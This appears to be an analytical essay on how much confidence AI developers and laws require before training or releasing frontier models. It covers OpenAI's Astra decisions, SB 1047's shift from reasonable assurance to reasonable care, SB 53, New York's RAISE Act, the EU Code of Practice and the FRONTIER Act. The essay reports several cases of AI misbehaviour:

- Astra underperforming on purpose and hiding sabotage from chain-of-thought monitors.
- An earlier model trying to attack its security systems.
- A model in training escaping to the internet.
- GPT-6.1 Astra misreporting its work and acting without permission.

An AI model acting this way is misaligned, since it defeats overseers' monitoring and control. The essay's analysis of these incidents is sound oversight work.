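In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was still dealing with this incident when it got worrying results from a different model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds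 of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI acted before it was sure, pausing the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and starting to monitor all of the model's use as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said on 18 August that the company had also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model gets rewards for succeeding at tasks) on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued so that OpenAI could gather evidence about the models' behaviour.

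OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model and stated that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI released the model on 3 September.

It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt development, because smaller-scale work on Astra continued during August. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet found the model to be Critical, but this is hard to reconcile with its practice of treating a model as over the threshold when it cannot rule that out. A better defence is that the rule requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI could point to its stricter controls as those safeguards. That defence would mean OpenAI was still writing the standard for Critical models while it was developing one.

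The evidence for "sufficiently minimize" addressed the risks that attackers might misuse Astra and that Astra might take harmful actions on its own. On misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To check for unauthorized actions, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Astra never tried to attack those systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried in 56 percent of the tests.

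These are large improvements over an earlier model, but OpenAI's standard is about the risk that remains. The refusal figures imply that Astra failed to refuse 8.5 percent of the requests, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This almost fivefold reduction lowers a in the simple formula above. But if each successful misuse of Astra is more than five times as likely to lead to severe harm, the total risk from the same number of attempts still goes up. OpenAI has other layers of protection, including classifiers that look for dangerous requests and limits on access to the most advanced cyber abilities, so neither figure describes the whole system. Astra made no attempts in the hacking tests, but even if the tests were independent and resembled real use, 300 of them without an attempt would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate was below about 1 percent.

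OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed a result that counted against the company's case. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When told to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security rules. Still, monitoring was supposed to be a second layer of protection that caught failures of alignment, and Astra's greater control over its chain of thought made that layer less dependable.

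The same two words have since applied to a rather different kind of release. On 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers a model built to find and exploit security flaws. The model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Because it is meant to do what Astra should refuse, the safety argument has to rest mainly on who may use it.

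### Safety cases before training continues

On 20 September a model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. On 28 September the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

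OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI described safety cases as "an aspirational north star" that it was working towards. It acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is difficult to foresee.

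*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), describes OpenAI's guidelines for AI training safety. The documentation covers how OpenAI trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report, which looks for weaknesses in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. Finally, the case goes to senior leaders, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. OpenAI also needs a plan to pause all the affected runs at once if staff later discover a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

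Neither Bu's account nor Mowshowitz's summary, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, mentions a limit on risk or a level of confidence that the argument must reach. The vetoes partly make up for this, because a run goes ahead only if every leader with a veto allows it. That is stricter than a majority vote and much stricter than leaving the decision to the person who wants the model. But the leaders all work for OpenAI and read the same documents, so their judgments are not independent. A veto alone also doesn't define how much risk is acceptable, so a chief scientist who accepts a 1 percent chance of disaster and one who accepts 1 in 100,000 could both follow the guidelines.

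OpenAI's clearest rule about doubt covers individual security alerts, and its documents contain no equally definite rule for deciding whether to begin a training run. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, a likely violation of a critical security boundary sends an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This places a high burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Under the September guidelines, the system also pauses a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

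Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI would be "miles ahead" of current practice if it carried out the guidelines in full. He doubted that they would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and worried about relying on a list of known risks. He also wanted OpenAI to count attempted misconduct as an incident even when its safeguards stop it. If OpenAI counted only completed incidents, strong containment would make the record look good whatever the model was trying to do.

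Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, reads OpenAI as assuming that its reinforcement learning must happen and then trying to minimize incidents. He thinks a company should instead have to guarantee, before it trains at all, that it won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. If that guarantee is hard to give, he considers that the company's problem. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if it were limited to what OpenAI could pay for and OpenAI did pay, but he would not accept unlimited damage, such as wrecking the internet. His distinction seems right, but applying it requires an estimate of how bad an escape could be, and the September incident came from a gap that OpenAI hadn't known about.

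The guidelines also have a narrow scope. They apply to reinforcement learning, not to the internal use or public release of a finished model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The *Preparedness Framework* still governs release. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise that framework, and in September that it was working on a separate framework to codify the training practices.

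### What has followed

On the day OpenAI published its guidelines, news broke that it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The cancellation shows that poor alignment results can stop a release at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that the new process works, because the guidelines concern training and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the decision as a normal part of business. OpenAI also hoped to train later models from the same base.

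By 18 November, OpenAI was saying that it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and has its strongest models try to break out of the training environment to test the containment. It says these requirements slow down releases but give it "greater confidence to safely move forward". This is the closest OpenAI comes to the language of high confidence, and "greater" is relative to its own earlier practice. At each stage, reviewers ask whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's abilities and access.

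David Robinson, who helped write the *Preparedness Framework* and has since left OpenAI, thinks that rules of this kind are not enough. According to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, he argued in *The Atlantic* that the company moves from one launch to the next too quickly to take the care it needs. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. OpenAI answered that it pauses training and holds back models when it needs to slow down, as it did twice in the autumn. But both the pauses and the cancellations came after something had gone wrong, and Robinson's complaint is that the company waits for problems before it strengthens its safeguards.

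Outside organisations may soon be able to check some of OpenAI's claims. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will send a team of six for four months to assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. These claims are specific, which makes them much easier to test than a commitment to "sufficiently minimize" risk.

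The terms of access are less generous than Altman's September pledge to match the employee-level access that Anthropic had promised its own evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but also concluded that the terms fall short of the pledge. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

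## California's SB 1047: from reasonable assurance to reasonable care

Companies can reword their own policies whenever they like, but in 2024 California came close to putting a confidence standard into law. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February. The bill covered only very large models and was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions from its introduction to September, when the legislature sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom. During that time, Wiener and his colleagues twice changed how sure a developer had to be.

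### "Reasonably exclude the possibility"

The first draft centred on a "positive safety determination", which a developer had to consider before it trained a model. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, a developer could make one if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A hazardous capability was one that could enable a critical harm that would be much more difficult to cause without such a model. The developer had to leave "a reasonable margin for safety" and allow for changes others might make to the model after training. A hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had trained the model further to bring it out.

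The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the draft of 20 March, explains that a developer was exempt from most of the bill's other duties if it made the determination excluding a hazardous capability and certified it under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but first had to protect it against theft, build a way to shut it down and write a safety and security protocol. It also could not train the model while there was an "unreasonable risk" that someone would use it to cause a critical harm, and the same test applied again before release.

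Wiener made this plainer in the 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It called the determination a "limited duty exemption" and replaced "shall" with "may", so developers could choose whether to seek it.

The standard was less severe than it sounds. A developer could claim the exemption if its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, and would be no more capable in general. A developer that claimed it mistakenly but in good faith stayed within the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties. A determination that a model qualified was unreasonable if the developer had overlooked foreseeable risks or foreseeable weaknesses in its tests. A risk was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable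 model, or one of several standards and testing bodies, had already identified it, so even in this draft the treatment of a mistaken determination depended partly on what others in the industry knew.

The April draft already used the phrase "reasonable assurance" for developers without the exemption. Their protocols had to provide reasonable assurance either that the developers would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that their safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harms. The developers also had to name in advance the tests and results that would let them exclude a hazardous capability.

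### "Reasonable assurance"

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. In the next draft, on 5 June, Wiener extended "reasonable assurance" to the exemption too. To qualify for it, a developer now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that its model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. He also specified that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", but the definition leaves open whether 95 percent or even 70 percent confidence would be enough.

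In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz welcomed the new wording as a clarification. The title refers to a different amendment, which restricted the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. He had also liked the exemption, because a company whose model was well behind the most capable safe models only had to point that out.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection disagreed with him and removed the exemption two weeks later. It explained why in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), its analysis for a hearing on 18 June. The committee found it confusing that developers had to assess a model before it existed. It also saw little sense in completely exempting some models from a bill whose premise was that all models above a certain size are risky.

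From the draft of 20 June onwards, the bill required every covered developer to have a protocol that provided reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model that "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". The committee also prohibited developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. The old wording had required them to "refrain" from doing so, which the committee feared might mean only that they should try their best not to.

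The June draft thus had both quantities that Ord and colleagues separated. "Unreasonable risk" was a limit on the danger, and "reasonable assurance" described how sure the developer had to be that it was below the limit. The bill gave no number for either.

### "Reasonable care"

The last big set of amendments, in August, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, summarized the amendments on 15 August, and LegiScan dates the amended text to 19 August.

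The final text, which the California Legislature passed on 28 and 29 August, used "reasonable care" in several duties. The protocol had to specify protections that would fulfil the developer's "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer had to take reasonable care in testing for such a risk. Before release, it had to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" and had to make sure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace harmful actions back to the model.

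Developers no longer had to state in advance which test results would be good enough. Instead, they had to describe a testing procedure before training and record the tests and results before release. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained that testing often involves trial and error, so a developer might be unable to specify it all at the start. Anthropic gave a similar reason two months later for dropping the fixed tests in its own policy. Both changes removed a pass mark that outsiders could have held the developer to.

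Two parts of the older standard survived. The bill still prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, however careful its developer had been. A senior officer also had to send the Attorney General a signed statement each year that assessed, among other things, the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent a critical harm. The bill did not specify what level of that risk was too high.

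### What the change did in law

Under a duty to provide reasonable assurance, the developer must have good grounds for believing that the model will not pose an unreasonable risk. If nobody can supply such grounds, the developer has not met the duty. A duty of reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct rather than the result, so a developer can meet it and still be unsure about the outcome.

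Neither phrase would have made a developer liable merely because a disaster had happened, since a well-founded assurance can turn out to be wrong and careful people can have accidents. The two drafts differed in what the Attorney General would have had to prove in court. Under the June draft, the Attorney General would have needed to show only that the evidence behind a protocol was too thin to give reasonable assurance. Under the August draft, the Attorney General would have had to show that a reasonable developer would have done more, or that the model's risk was unreasonable. If the evidence was too poor to settle either point, the developer would have won. The amendment therefore moved much of the burden of proof, in the sense used in the first section, from the developer to the state.

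California law already required reasonable care. The Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis. A developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe could have expected a lawsuit with or without SB 1047. The bill would have added duties to publish a protocol, keep test records and hire an outside auditor every year, which would have given a court much more evidence about the developer's conduct.

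It would also have given courts four considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive" in judging that conduct: the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. Earlier drafts had contained a very similar list, but only for model jury instructions that courts could choose to adopt, and in August it became part of the legal test.

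The comparison with other developers helps a company if the whole industry is equally unprepared. But the comparison was not conclusive, so a court could have found the common practice careless, as in the tugboat cases that *Operational Agency* cites. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) discusses a possible example, the publication of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which lets anyone download and alter them. People have removed the safeguards from such models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might decide that publishing a dangerous model's weights is careless, even if several companies do it.

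The August amendments also weakened enforcement. Earlier drafts let the Attorney General seek a fine for a violation that had not yet harmed anyone, but the final text allowed fines only for violations that caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that cost was $100 million. A court could also award damages. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction before any harm occurred. Calvin called the bar for this "high but reachable", since California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. Brookings considered the limits on enforcement the most significant amendment in the final bill.

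### One developer under three drafts

In this version of the earlier example, Northlake, the invented company that wants to sell access to its model Heron, follows the best practice in its industry. It runs every test its competitors run and installs filters and monitoring as good as theirs. Outside experts conclude that without these safeguards, Heron could help a small group make a dangerous pathogen. They then attack the safeguards for six weeks and break them twice. Northlake repairs both faults, and a last round of attacks fails. When the directors ask whether the safeguards would hold against determined attackers for a year, the staff say they do not know.

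| Draft | What Northlake needs | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Grounds to exclude a hazardous capability, or a protocol that provides reasonable assurance that the safeguards will prevent critical harms | It does not get the exemption, and its protocol falls short |
| 20 June | A protocol that provides reasonable assurance that Heron will not pose an unreasonable risk | Its protocol falls short |
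| 19 August | Reasonable care in testing and safeguards, and no unreasonable risk at release | It probably meets the duty of care, and the release depends on whether the risk is unreasonable |

The April result is the clearest, because the experts have found the capability that Northlake would need to rule out. Northlake's fallback is a protocol that provides assurance about the safeguards, but its own staff will not give that assurance.

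Under the June draft, Northlake could try to argue that its doubts are small enough. Suppose its staff, when pressed, estimate a 70 percent chance that the safeguards will hold and a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe if they fail. If the risk is negligible while the safeguards hold, the total risk is 0.3 × 0.01, or 3 in 1,000. Northlake would have to persuade a court that 3 in 1,000 is a reasonable risk of mass casualties, and that guesses made under pressure amount to assurance that the true figure is no higher, either of which would be difficult.

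Under the August draft, a court would compare Northlake with other careful developers, so nobody would have to decide whether 70 percent is enough. Northlake does well on that comparison, but following best practice is not a complete defence, because its staff's doubts are also evidence about its conduct. An engineer who does not know whether a bridge will hold should not open it to traffic, even if the design follows all the usual methods. The Attorney General could argue that a reasonable company in Northlake's position would have tested for longer or sold access to fewer customers. Northlake would reply that its competitors had released similar models with the same doubts. The bill did not determine which argument should win, and no court ever ruled on the question.

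The prohibition on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk would still apply, but the uncertainty now helps Northlake. If nobody knows whether the safeguards will hold, the Attorney General will struggle to prove, before any harm occurs, that the risk is unreasonable.

The two standards can also differ in the other direction. Suppose another company tests its model badly, but the model happens to be weaker than several others that everyone agrees are harmless. The company could have claimed the exemption under the April version of the bill. Under the August version, it would have breached its duty of care, but it would have paid no fine because its carelessness endangered nobody.

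### Who pressed for the change, and why

Business groups opposed the demand for confidence from the start. In April the California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber (2024), called the bill's requirements "confusing and infeasible". By June it was arguing that the exemption put developers in a "perpetual catch-22", because they had to test a model to know whether it qualified but could not train the model until they knew. The Assembly committee quoted this objection when it abolished the exemption. A developer can indeed learn little about a model before training it, but the Chamber was wrong to say that the rule prevented companies from training frontier models "altogether", since the exemption was optional and a developer without one could still train a model under the bill's other duties.

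The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken the United States' lead in AI. Other opponents focused on the level of confidence, claiming that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. A group of Caltech researchers wrote in a letter that this was "virtually impossible".

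The Brookings article, published two days before the veto, agreed with the Caltech researchers that nobody could reach such a degree of confidence, but it pointed out that the bill did not require it. When the researchers released their letter, the text called for reasonable assurance and expressly excluded full or practical certainty. Brookings thought this misdescription had probably helped get the standard removed. It also disputed the claim that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee a misuse of their software. Perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake about a model would not have qualified. The August amendments removed the penalty of perjury anyway.

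Brookings is right that the bill did not require the proof or guarantees that critics objected to. The critics' practical worry is harder to dismiss, because Brookings itself acknowledged that it is difficult to discover everything a frontier model can do and that the methods for doing so were still developing. Northlake cannot give even reasonable assurance, and a real developer with a sufficiently capable model might have been in the same position. A supporter of the June draft could answer that such a developer should not release its model yet.

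Anthropic's influence is the easiest to document. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) sent the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Buffy Wicks, a letter headed "Support if Amended". The letter proposed that the bill hold companies responsible for causing catastrophes and move away from enforcement before any harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Reasonable care suits that approach because a court that steps in after a disaster naturally asks how the company behaved. In a statement reported by Zeff (2024), Wiener said he believed the amendments had addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry".

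In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz also traced many of the August changes to Anthropic's suggestions. He listed the switch to reasonable care, which he called "a more relaxed standard", among the most important amendments. He still supported the weakened bill, and expected its main benefit to come from transparency, because outsiders could read and criticize each developer's protocol.

In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the benefits now probably outweighed the costs, but said it was not certain. Two days earlier, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) had written to the Speaker of the Assembly that the amendments added flexibility and clarity, but that substantial problems remained with how the bill was constructed.

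Calvin, explaining the sponsors' position, wrote that models can behave in unexpected ways and that nobody can foresee every harm, so the bill should focus on testing and reducing risk. He also preferred reasonable care because it is the most common standard in existing liability law. The second reason has some merit, since developers and courts would have had a great deal of precedent to work with. The first could equally support keeping the stricter standard. If models are so unpredictable that a careful developer cannot be reasonably sure about them, a legislature can either lower the standard or keep such models off the market until someone can meet it. Calvin's explanation includes no reason to prefer lowering the standard.

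Brookings conceded that reasonable assurance was less well established than reasonable care, which has centuries of case law behind it, though reasonable assurance had probably required more care and more confidence. It expected the amendment to bring "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment". That seems a fair account of the trade-off, but the added certainty would have had limits. The old cases are about matters such as carriages, factories and medicine, and courts would still have had to work out what a reasonable developer does with a model that nobody fully understands.

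### The veto

The Assembly approved the reasonable-care version on 28 August 2024, by 41 votes to 9 according to Fortune (2024), and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to which models the bill covered. It applied only to the largest and most expensive ones, which he argued could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so imposed stringent standards on even the basic functions of a large model. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

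The governor did not cite the confidence standard among his reasons for vetoing SB 1047. Wiener had already replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care by then. A year after the veto, when Anthropic endorsed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, it still contrasted that bill's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Brookings, however, had described the final version of SB 1047 as leaving the details of each protocol to the developer.

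## Laws and bills since 2025: what developers or governments must show

Senator Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It uses neither the term "reasonable assurance" nor "reasonable care". It requires large developers to publish their own rules for managing catastrophic risk, follow them and report honestly on what they find. New York and Illinois have enacted related laws. The European Union requires more, because developers must also decide whether the risk is acceptable and justify that decision to a regulator. In Washington, the debate is mostly about what the government would have to show before it could stop a model.

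### California: keeping to a published framework

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Under the full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

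Those figures define how large a disaster must be to count, but SB 53 sets no limit on its probability and therefore no level of acceptable risk. The word "material" presumably excludes trivial risks, but the law attaches no probability to it.

The main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, tests its models against them, applies safeguards, and reviews whether the safeguards are adequate before it releases a model. The company chooses the thresholds. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

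Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. The Attorney General would have to show that the company failed to publish a required document, report a serious incident or follow its own framework, or that it made a materially false or misleading statement. Releasing a dangerous model is not in itself a violation. A wrong statement about risk is also not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

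Northlake could easily comply with this law, even though its staff do not know whether Heron's safeguards would hold for a year. Suppose Northlake promises in its framework to release a model only when its safety committee considers the remaining risk acceptable. If the committee hears the staff's doubts and accepts the risk, and Northlake publishes a fair summary, it has complied. But if a competitor sets a limit of 1 in 100,000 in its framework and then releases a similar model with an estimated risk of 3 in 1,000, it has broken its framework and could face a fine. More precise promises therefore carry more legal risk, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. A company can also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

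SB 53 specifies levels of proof only for whistleblowers' employment disputes, with which courts have long experience, and not for the risk of a catastrophe. If an employee shows that reporting a danger probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. This protection also matters to the rest of the law, since employees are the most likely to know when a published summary is misleading.

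### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a rule much like the central one in SB 1047. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. She signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

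New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* banned unreasonable risk when it was first signed, but a later signed amendment repealed the entire article containing the ban. The replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers transparency, reporting, disclosure and violations, and does not include the ban.

The ban, like the one in SB 1047, would have required the state to prove that a risk was unreasonable. But it would have let the state act against a dangerous model even if the developer had kept all its promises. Neither California nor New York now has such a rule in its frontier AI law. Both laws say that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but this is a statement of purpose and creates no duty.

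New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model, as California does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says lawmakers dropped provisions for outside audits and whistleblower protections, which would have helped outsiders check those reports. They kept a rule that developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. New York will therefore learn of most incidents sooner, but developers still decide beforehand how much risk to take.

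Illinois's law, SB 315, adds an annual outside audit. With an audit, the state may not have to find out for itself whether a company followed its framework. But an auditor who checks only for compliance doesn't assess whether the framework is strict enough, and could honestly approve a company whose framework promised very little.

### The European Union: the provider decides, and the Commission can object

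The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons and loss of control over a model. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

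Under that chapter, the company first writes its own acceptance criteria. For each of the main risks, it defines measurable tiers, usually based on what a model can do, and must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company must explain why a model that meets the criteria poses an acceptable risk. It then applies the criteria with a safety margin, which must allow for abilities that the tests missed, improvements after testing, and people getting around the safeguards.

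The company may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict or withdraw it. SB 53 has no such rule. The Code's margin also reflects Ord and colleagues' point about flawed arguments more closely than the American state laws do, because it requires the company to allow for errors in its own assessment. If Heron scored just below a threshold on tests that its testers distrusted, Northlake would have to treat the score as too close to the threshold.

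The Code sets no number for the margin or for acceptable risk, so Northlake decides how close is too close. A number alone might not have settled the question, as Anthropic found with its 6× buffer.

The company's decision is open to challenge. It must send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the decision, describes the margin and lists foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, which is why OpenAI keeps such a list. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and get access to models to evaluate them. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a danger.

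If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's release or order the company to withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers also apply to companies that have signed the Code, because the duty to mitigate risk comes from the Act.

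The burden of proof is therefore divided between the company and the Commission. The company must first justify its decision, but it does not need the Commission's approval before it releases a model. After that, the Commission needs evidence for its concern, but it does not have to prove that a catastrophe is likely. In Northlake's case, two broken safeguards and a staff that cannot vouch for the repairs might well be enough evidence. The Commission would still have to learn about these problems, which depends largely on whether Northlake reports them candidly and whether the AI Office has the staff to test the report.

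### The FRONTIER Act: weighing benefits against catastrophe

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Unlike the state laws, the bill defines how much safety is enough. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), mitigation is acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

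This is a standard of a different kind from Northlake's 1 in 100,000, because the permitted risk rises with the value of the model. In the simplest reading, the benefits must exceed the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by its cost. With invented figures, the highest permitted probability would be:

| Anticipated benefits | Cost of the catastrophe | Probability at which they balance |
|---|---|---|
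| $1 billion | $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 |
| $20 billion | $1 trillion | 1 in 50 |
| $20 billion | $10 trillion | 1 in 500 |
| $100 billion | $1 trillion | 1 in 10 |

Northlake's staff put the risk from Heron at about 3 in 1,000. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $3 billion, so Heron would easily satisfy the FRONTIER Act if it is worth $20 billion. With the same estimate, Northlake would have failed under the June 2024 draft of SB 1047. A verifier could avoid this result under the FRONTIER Act by giving deaths more weight than any sum of money, which the definition allows but does not require.

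The FRONTIER Act's definition also treats safeguards as acceptable once benefits exceed risks, even if an inexpensive improvement is available. The British "reasonably practicable" principle would require Northlake to install an inexpensive filter even if Heron's benefits already exceeded its risks. The Act's comparison depends on a forecast of benefits that will often come from the developer, whose sales plans give it reason to be optimistic.

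The bill would require companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier gets unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and it must report at least every six months. If it recommends changes, the company has 14 days to describe what it will do. The verifier then has a week to give a signed opinion, in its "professional judgment", on whether those actions are adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. The word "ensure" suggests a high level of confidence, but the bill does not define that level.

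Smaller frontier developers would face a lighter check. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the same period would need a yearly audit of whether it had "substantially complied" with its own framework. The largest companies would need both the audit and the verifier.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of independent verification and campaigns for it, praised the bill for holding companies and verifiers to a single public standard while leaving the methods open. It expects competition among verifiers to improve those methods. Competition could also make verification laxer, since the developer chooses its verifier and may prefer a lenient one. The bill's main safeguard against this is that the government must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have lacked acceptable mitigation. A verifier can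 defend itself by showing that it found the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and was ignored, which gives it a strong reason to report its doubts. But nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe unless it had committed wilful misconduct, so a careless one would risk only its licence.

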